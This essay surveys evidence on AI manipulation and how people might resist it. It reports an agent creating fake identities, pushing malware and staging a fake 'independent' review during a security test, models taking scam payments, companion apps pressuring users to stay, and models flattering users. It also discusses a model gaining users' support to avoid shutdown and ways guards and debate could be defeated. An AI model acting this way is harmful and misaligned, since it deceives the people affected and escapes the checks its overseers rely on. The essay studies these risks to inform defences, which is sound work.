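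Only the guarded buyers were hard to cheat. They paid in 21% of the conversations that the seller didn't refuse or abandon. They wanted a sign that the seller was a real person they could find again, such as a full name or a phone number. Kimi K3 made up a phone number in 16 of these conversations and got paid in all 16.

Models acting as sellers recognised the scam in 472 conversations and still took the money in 133 of them. In one, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reasoned that the arrangement seemed legitimate because "I do intend to deliver", although it had no furniture and no van.

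At 1.5 cents each, 100,000 such conversations would cost about $1,500, and if 1% of them led to a victim paying $70, they would bring in $70,000. The criminal would make far less if only 1% of the people who reply become victims. If the criminal sends 100,000 messages and 1.7% of people reply, as in the political campaign described earlier, there will be 1,700 conversations and 17 victims, who pay $1,190 in total. Squire also points out that a real scammer needs a convincing listing, an account that the website doesn't delete and a way to move the money, and cheaper conversations don't lower the cost of any of these.

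AI can also put more sceptical people at risk. Herley's scammers used absurd emails to avoid wasting time on sceptics. When an AI holds the conversations, they take almost none of the scammer's time, so it makes sense to talk to sceptics too, even though they may still be much harder to fool.

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. Squire's figures seem to conflict with this, perhaps because most of Squire's successful scams were over by the third turn, while a romance scam goes on for weeks and the model has to reread much of the history. The prices companies charge for models have also been falling.

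If automation does spread, fraud could get much worse even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how well AI persuades compared with a trained person. Automation could let a fraudster hold 100,000 conversations, and nobody has enough trained people to do that.

### The agent and the maintainer

In all these cases, somebody told the AI to manipulate people or gave it a script for doing so. In July 2026, an agent started manipulating people without such instructions, and those people did not know they were part of a test.

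The UK's AI Security Institute tested how well seven models could hack into simulated networks. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, of which 43 used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to solve the challenge by getting malicious code into free software on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. It had apparently picked the wrong project, one unrelated to the test. The agent looked up the project's two maintainers, the volunteers who decide which changes to accept. It then opened an account under an invented identity and submitted a change that it described as a fix for a crash. It also emailed both maintainers, posing as people who didn't exist,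 and sent files meant for them or their AI coding tools to run.

Then someone warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent denied it and told a real maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair", according to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026). It had a second fake account ready, and planned to wait a few minutes before posting from it so that the comment would look independent, according to a summary of its reasoning in AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026). The agent used the second account to say that it had reviewed the code and found no malware, then used the first to thank the second for the independent verification. It also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered coming back under yet another name.

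The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code ran it in an isolated environment built for that purpose, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no evidence of real harm. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and shut everything down within about an hour.

The invented second reviewer was an attempt at what Cialdini calls social proof. The agents also adapted to their targets. One signed off in Danish when writing to a Danish speaker, according to a reader's summary of the technical report posted below Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). But the manipulation was fairly clumsy, and the maintainer, an unpaid volunteer, resisted it with ordinary caution. The maintainer could inspect the code, had a public warning from someone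 else and had no reason to hurry. AISI is more worried and says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

AISI set up the test in ways that made this behaviour more likely. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the task instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules, though agents also overstepped when the instructions were correct. Nobody had told them not to deceive people. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." The security expert Bruce Schneier read the prompt and concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking them.

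Schneier and Mitchell have a point about the test, but a person hired for the same job would probably not have thought it included harassing a stranger. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later judged the behaviour severe. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Scientific American that AI companies have multibillion-dollar incentives to stop their models behaving like this "and they still can't do it".

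It is also unclear what the agent believed. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. But when Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the situation, the model frequently attacked even in cases where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. The belief that nobody real was involved may therefore have been more an excuse for attacking than the reason for it.

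AISI can't yet say how likely such behaviour is outside tests, and one agent's failure is little evidence about how persuasive a better one would be. The incident is more relevant to motive. The agent didn't hate maintainers and, as far as anyone knows, had no plan beyond solving the puzzle. Deceiving people was one of the ways it tried to solve it.

### Goodbyes and flattery

The maintainer had never met the agent and had no reason to care what it thought. Many people now talk to the same chatbot every day, and some grow fond of it. It can influence them even though they usually know it's a machine.

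Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. In 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular ones. In about two in five, the chatbot responded with emotional pressure. It might ask why the user was leaving so soon, say it would be lonely, or mention a photo the user hadn't seen yet. One of the six apps, which focused on wellbeing, never did this, so a company can evidently build a companion that doesn't pressure users to stay.

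The team then tested such replies on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The most effective ones led to up to 14 times as much conversation after the goodbye as a plain farewell did. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment, and many said afterwards that the pressure made them more likely to give up the app. A few extra minutes of chat is a small loss, but this is one of the few experiments in which an AI measurably got people to do something they had just decided not to do.

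Flattery is more common and harder to notice. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models approved of what users had done about 50% more often than humans did, even when the user described deceiving or hurting someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. Flattery can therefore harm people without tricking them out of money, for example if a friendship ends because neither side will apologise.

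Some users have gone further and campaigned to keep a particular model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but users protested so strongly that it restored the model for paying customers within days. Some described the loss as a bereavement. Users protested again when OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in early 2026. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that Narayanan, who expects AI to be an ordinary technology in most respects, called such changes in a model's personality "a whole new switching cost".

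Many of these users said that GPT-4o helped them, so it would be wrong to treat them all as victims. Customers have also campaigned to bring back discontinued soft drinks. There is no good evidence that GPT-4o set out to recruit its supporters. But thousands of people who would be upset to lose it would be very useful to a model that was trying to avoid being switched off, and it could gain their support without outarguing anyone at OpenAI.

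Longer-term harm is hard to measure. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a four-week trial with 981 people in 2025. Those who used ChatGPT most each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, but lonely people may simply use chatbots more. Companies now face wrongful-death suits over their chatbots (Tech Policy Press, 2026), and the courts may turn up better evidence about individual cases than surveys can. Venita Subramanian, a policy fellow, argues in the same newsletter that hourly reminders that a companion is an AI can't prevent emotional overreliance. That seems likely, since users already know they are talking to an AI.

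### Influence that nobody planned

A fraudster who tells a model to befriend a pensioner intends the manipulation, but training can also produce flattery that nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic intended.

When developers train a chatbot on people's ratings, they commonly use a second model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and train the chatbot to score well with that model. Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over an honest one 55% of the time. In the usual mathematical model of such choices, the flattering answer's score is higher by

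ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

The standard form of this training then multiplies the odds that the chatbot gives the flattering answer by e^(0.20/β). The developer chooses β, and a higher β keeps the chatbot closer to how it behaved before. If β is 0.1, the odds are multiplied by about 7.4, so a chatbot that used to flatter half the time would do so about 88% of the time, although the raters preferred flattery only slightly.

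Something like this seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised nearly everything users said. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

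This counts as manipulation under the definition used here, which doesn't require intent. In practice, though, a fraudster can change tactics when the victim gets suspicious, while a flattering chatbot has no hidden goal to pursue and may stop if the user asks for blunt criticism. But unlike fraud, the flattery gives the police no one to arrest, because users commit no crime when they give flattering replies a thumbs-up.

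The companion apps fall in between. De Freitas's team couldn't tell whether the clingy goodbyes came from a company's instructions to the model, from training for longer chats, or from romantic fiction the model had learned from. But if an executive sees that the goodbyes lengthen conversations and leaves them in place, the company has arguably started to intend them.

Training on approval can also produce behaviour that looks much more deliberate. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained small models to earn good ratings from simulated users, some of whom would reward harmful advice, and the models learned to give it. In one case, a model told a man recovering from drug addiction to take some methamphetamine to get through a hard week at work. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise them from what they wrote, and treated the other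 98% properly. A company that tested such a model on typical users would therefore find very little wrong.

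## Could people hold out against a far more capable manipulator?

Most of the people in these cases didn't know an AI was trying to manipulate them. Someone guarding a dangerous AI system would know, and could decide in advance never to give in. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since 2002 that such a decision wouldn't hold, and he has played a game to make the point.

### The AI-box games

One player pretends to be an AI sealed in a computer, the "box", and the other plays a gatekeeper, the only one who can let it out. They type messages to each other for at least two hours, and if the gatekeeper still refuses, the AI player pays a small sum. In 2002, Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell with $10 at stake and David McFadzean with $20 at stake, and both let him out.

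Yudkowsky then wrote detailed rules, some of which make it harder for the AI to win. The AI player can't offer real money or win by a trick, such as getting the gatekeeper to type "You are out" in answer to another question. The gatekeeper can refuse for any reason or none.

But the gatekeeper can't end the conversation, ask a friend or insist on a committee. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. The AI player also decides the result of every test, so if the AI hands over a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that it works. These rules take away most of the defences people would have against a real AI.

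Later results were mixed. Yudkowsky played three more games for larger stakes, won one, lost two and stopped. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage reports two wins and argues that it is far easier for the AI to win than most people assume. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* gives a losing gatekeeper's account. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player got the gatekeeper to release nanobots of the AI's own design into the atmosphere. This would have freed a real AI, but it didn't count as a win under Yudkowsky's rules.

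Yudkowsky calls the games "strictly anecdotal evidence", which is about right. Three wins in five games would fit a true success rate of anything from 15% to 95% even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, and they weren't. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who wanted to keep a superhuman AI in a box and said they couldn't imagine it persuading them. These people may have been easier to persuade than they sound, because they already took dangerous AI seriously and were willing to spend an evening arguing with a pretend one. Nobody knows how many other people have played and never reported the result.

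The players also agree to keep the conversation secret. Yudkowsky wanted to stop outsiders from reading the winning argument and deciding that they wouldn't have fallen for it. But secrecy stops them from checking whether the argument would work for a real AI. Some forum readers suspect that the AI player argued that news of a gatekeeper's defeat would make people take the danger more seriously, which a real AI couldn't argue.

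*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* compares gatekeepers with prison guards, who rarely release prisoners, even those cleverer than they are. It argues that Yudkowsky probably couldn't persuade a real guard to release him in a few hours. That seems right, but a manipulator may have much longer. In 2015 Joyce Mitchell, who supervised a prison tailor shop in New York State, smuggled hacksaw blades to two murderers she had got to know over many months, and they escaped.

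### Could manipulation go far beyond the human range?

Yudkowsky argued in 2002 that "Humans are not secure", however secure the box holding the AI is. Bostrom makes the same point in *Superintelligence*. Programmers still find holes in software after decades of attacking and repairing it, and nobody has repaired brains this way. Brains evolved to deal only with other people and animals, so they may have weaknesses that no con man has found, just as the Go program KataGo had one that professionals missed for years.

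In the conversation with Mounk, Soares points to people who already do what a chatbot tells them. Some users talked to one for up to 16 hours a day while it told them they were the chosen one and didn't need to sleep. Others pass each other coded messages on internet forums, often because their AI asked them to. These chatbots had no plan and weren't very intelligent. But a product with hundreds of millions of users will reach some very vulnerable people, so these cases are weak evidence of how a healthy, suspicious guard would respond.

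A guard might also give in to a manipulator without realizing it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that it is a mistake to picture AI persuasion as a salesman's pitch. If an AI had given you excellent advice for months, it would be in your interest to believe it, and people who doubted everything it told them would fall behind those who didn't. It might then mislead you without lying, by showing you some true facts and leaving out others.

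There may be a limit to how much even a far more capable manipulator could persuade people. People can ignore messages, and no argument works on someone who doesn't read it, which is why the box game has to forbid walking away. People's beliefs also depend on things outside the conversation, such as their own memories, their friends and their idea of who they are. And persuasiveness has risen slowly with computing power. Hackenburg's team found in 2025 that it rose about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, a model trained with a thousand times as much computing would gain only about 5 points.

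A manipulator also needs feedback to improve, and feedback from real people is slow. A Go program can play itself millions of times, but an AI testing whether one approach works on 2% of people and another on 1% would need about 2,300 conversations using each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. In an argument published on the VUB website, Ginis points out that companies already run such tests on whole populations. Ginis compares their methods to cracking a password by trying endless combinations, and expects new systems to predict for whom, when and why a message works.

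A popular chatbot could get through 4,600 ordinary conversations very quickly, so it could become very good at keeping people chatting or selling them things. But fewer than 4,600 people guard dangerous AI systems, and any of them might report a failed attempt. An AI would have to learn on ordinary people, and what it learned might not work on guards.

### What would settle it

The box game would make a decent experiment with a few changes. Researchers could pick gatekeepers at random from people who do security work, offer each a month's pay for holding out, and let a current AI model play the prisoner. They could publish every transcript and repeat the experiment with each new generation of models. If the AI's success rate kept rising with message length and speed held fixed, that would be evidence against a ceiling on persuasion. Champion debaters matched AI when it had to write at human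 length and speed, which is consistent with a ceiling, but that was a single comparison.

It would also help to know whether different persuaders win over the same people. Suppose ten different persuaders each succeed with 20% of listeners. If it's always the same 20%, an AI that mastered all ten styles would still win over only 20%. If each style's success with a listener is independent of the others', an AI that could pick the right style for each listener would win over about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An AI could then be far more persuasive than any human without discovering anything new about the brain.

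### Advisers that are always wrong

A guard can resist manipulation only if they notice it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether people notice when an AI that argues well keeps misleading them. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an "advisor" for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie.

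On the first four questions, the AI was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows the share of participants who adopted the AI's answer on the fifth question.

| Participant's view of the fifth question | Saw correct answers? | AI always right before | AI always wrong before |
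|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure, and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Sure, and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row had no measurable effect on the AI's influence, since the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. With feedback, people trusted the AI less. Most of the unsure ones still followed it after it had just been wrong four times, though about 40% of them would have switched by chance alone.

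People who saw the correct answers knew that the always-wrong AI was unreliable, and rated it 2.5 out of 7. But they couldn't tell why it was wrong, and rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely. This is a serious weakness in a guard, because someone who mistakes sabotage for a series of errors may report a fault and keep using the system.

Being sure of your answer helps only if the answer is right. When Jones and colleagues combined the experiments, the AI was about 17 points more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood among people who were 90% sure of their view, but only about 1 point among those who were 50% sure. However, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who enjoy thinking hard were somewhat harder to mislead, but those who said they knew the subject were not. The AI was most likely to succeed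 when it began with flattery.

In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 got people to agree with it 83% of the time, while human advisers managed 65%. The humans did worst when they had to argue for a wrong answer after giving the right one themselves, winning only 26% of those final conversations. This counts against the cunning argument, because it suggests that ordinary people aren't very good at lying about a subject like physics.

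Several conditions favoured the AI. Participants earned nothing for being right, had little at stake and couldn't look anything up, and most were students. A guard with a manual and a reason to care should do better. But the AI had only a few minutes with each question, and the models tested were well behind the best ones of late 2026.

### Chess with lying advisers

People can use chess to test advice from experts they can't fully understand. *Deception Chess* describes the first of two games that the forum user Zane organised in 2023, in which a fairly weak player called Alex faced a stronger computer. Three better players advised him, and he knew that two of them were lying.

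Alex won. He judged each move on its merits instead of trying to work out who was honest, avoided risky positions, and took it as a good sign when all three advisers agreed. But at the end he thought there was a 70% chance that Aphyer, one of the liars, was the honest adviser. Aphyer had given mostly good advice to build trust and planned to betray him later, but the computer's position collapsed first. At one point Aphyer invented a danger to Alex's queen to scare him off a strong-looking move, but the danger turned out to be real and the move would have been a blunder.

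Zane, the honest adviser, recommended a good sacrifice near the end, and nobody trusted it. When someone can't follow the reasoning, good advice can look just as suspicious as bad advice. In the second game, a beginner with much stronger advisers lost when he was short of time and made a disastrous capture that the honest adviser had warned him against.

Two games are weak evidence. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposed getting more data by having AIs play every part, including the player who receives the advice. That player would choose a move before hearing the advice and could then change it, which would show whether the advice had an effect. People could likewise write down their own decision before consulting an AI adviser, so that they can see what the conversation changed.

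Suspicion can also make a group's decisions worse. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) had groups of four AI agents discuss and vote on chess moves, and scored their final positions in hundredths of a pawn. Honest groups had a median score of +198, which fell to −116 when one agent argued for weak moves. Warning the agents that one of them might be an imposter raised that to +72, but the same warning reduced an honest group's score to +46.5, about half the drop that an imposter caused. If you treat these medians as averages, the warning adds 188 points when there is an imposter and subtracts 151.5 when there isn't, so it's worth giving only if the chance of an imposter is above about 45%. The results come from 20 games each and may not carry over to people.

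### Checking elsewhere, and waiting

No published trials seem to have tested call-backs, waiting periods or two-person approval against an AI manipulator, so the evidence for them is indirect.

Checking through a second channel means confirming a claim by a route that the person making it doesn't control. In 2024 a Ferrari executive got a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The executive asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. The fraud against Arup that year might have failed if the employee had phoned the chief financial officer on a known number.

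This works because it doesn't depend on spotting a liar from their manner, which people do barely better than chance. The feedback in Jones's third experiment, also a kind of second channel, cut the always-wrong AI's success from 48% to 21% among people who were confident and correct.

But the channel has to be independent. In the politician's case from *Powerful misaligned AIs*, a chief of staff, a think tank's report and many emails from voters also support the claim that an adviser is disloyal, but all of that support traces back to the same AI. As more people use the same few assistants to write and check things, independent sources will be harder to find, so a paper record or a visit in person may be worth the trouble.

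A delay removes the pressure to act at once, which most phone scams rely on. It also gives people time to check and lets some of a conversation's effect wear off. Most of the AI's effect on political opinions had worn off ten months later, though we can't infer from that how much wears off overnight.

US law gives people three business days to cancel many purchases from doorstep sellers, but few buyers seem to do so, perhaps because people like to stick to their decisions. It would be safer if a decision lapsed unless the person confirmed it the next day. They would also need to be out of contact with the AI until then, or it would have another day to work on them. And in an emergency, whether real or arranged by the AI, waiting may seem more dangerous than acting.

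### Keeping the messages short

Jones and colleagues tried a much stricter limit than the one that helped the debaters catch up. Their AI could only say which answer was correct. On the fifth question, these hints changed 17% of people's answers, compared with 42% for full conversations.

However, conversation also helped people spot false claims. Among people who got no feedback and disagreed with the AI on one of the first four questions, conversation persuaded 81% when the AI was right and 48% when it was wrong. Bare hints persuaded 25% and 32%, respectively. So the limit protected people from bad advice mainly by making them less likely to follow any advice, and it removed the explanations that would have helped them tell good advice from bad.

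That may be acceptable for a guard, who doesn't need the AI's opinion on whether to release it, but it's a poor choice for a scientist who wants its help with a cure. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests limiting how much time people spend with AI and giving them ways to verify that they are talking to a human. An organisation could also bar anyone who can release the AI from reading its messages. The AI would then have to persuade someone who does read them to persuade a person who can release it.

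### Five guards

Suppose five people guard an AI, and each has a 10% chance of giving in. If their decisions are independent and any one of them can release the AI, the chance that it gets out is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If all five have to agree, the chance is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

The guards probably aren't independent, though, because all five share much the same evolved vulnerabilities. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the AI has found an approach that works on everybody, and that otherwise each guard gives in independently about 8.2% of the time. Each guard's overall chance of giving in is then still 10%.

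| Who must agree to open the box | Independent guards | Guards with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 41% | 36% |
| Any three | 0.86% | 2.5% |
| All five | 0.001% | 2.0% |

The shared weakness makes it 2,000 times more likely that all five guards give in. Adding more guards hardly helps, because even 50 would all give in at least 2% of the time. Choosing guards who differ in training, loyalties and sources of information would help more, as would keeping some of them from talking to the AI at all.

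Guards can also influence each other. A guard who gives in becomes a human ally for the AI, whom the other guards already know. But a guard who reports a strange conversation can alert the other four, much as a public warning helped the GitHub maintainer refuse the malicious code. Yudkowsky suggested a version of the box game in which the AI can talk secretly to each member of a committee and any member can report the conversation, truthfully or not. He didn't have time to run it, but it would be more informative than another game with one gatekeeper.

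Requiring everyone's agreement is also dangerous when the decision is whether to switch an AI off, because the AI then needs only one person to side with it to stay on. With these guards, it has a 41% chance of finding one. An organisation would therefore want to require everyone's consent to release an AI but only one person's to stop it. The company running the AI would then have to accept more unnecessary shutdowns.

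### A second AI to argue the other side

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed having two AIs debate each other in front of a human judge. The judge might not be able to find the flaw in one AI's clever argument, but the other AI could point it out, and checking a flaw is usually easier than finding it.

Researchers have tested whether debate helps a judge answer questions about a story the judge can't read. Two debaters who can read it argue for different answers and quote passages, and software confirms that the quotations are real. For comparison, a single "consultant" argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. When Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters in 2023, judges were right 84% of the time with a debate and 74% with a consultant. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with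 60% when they had no help.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' mistakes in the human consultancies to the consultant hiding the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent has every reason to bring that evidence up. Jones and colleagues point out that Khan's team also found that, with a single consultant, the truth had less of an advantage when the consultant argued better. Debate is therefore most useful in the case that worries Yudkowsky, where the adviser is very persuasive.

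But the answer to a question about a story is in the text, and a judge can check quotations from it. Many important decisions have no such text. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried debate on other kinds of questions in 2024, with weaker AIs as judges, it still beat a single consultant but didn't always beat letting the judge answer alone. The beginner in the second chess game had an honest adviser arguing against the liars and still lost, because he couldn't judge the arguments in the time he had.

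*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* treats resisting manipulation as a matter of repeatedly checking the AI's claims. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If these rates are at most 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 30% of the time and five checks at most about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). The five-check figure holds only if the rates stay that low whatever the AI has said before, and a manipulator would try to steer the person towards questions where the checks are weak.

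The two AIs also have to be real opponents. Copies of one model may share its blind spots or goals, and they could agree on a lie. *Powerful misaligned AIs* recommends giving AIs with conflicting goals the chance to expose each other and not letting copies share a large memory. It also warns that a person who sees two trusted advisers contradict each other may stop trusting both, or just pick a favourite. A guard who can't tell which AI is right can at least leave the box shut.
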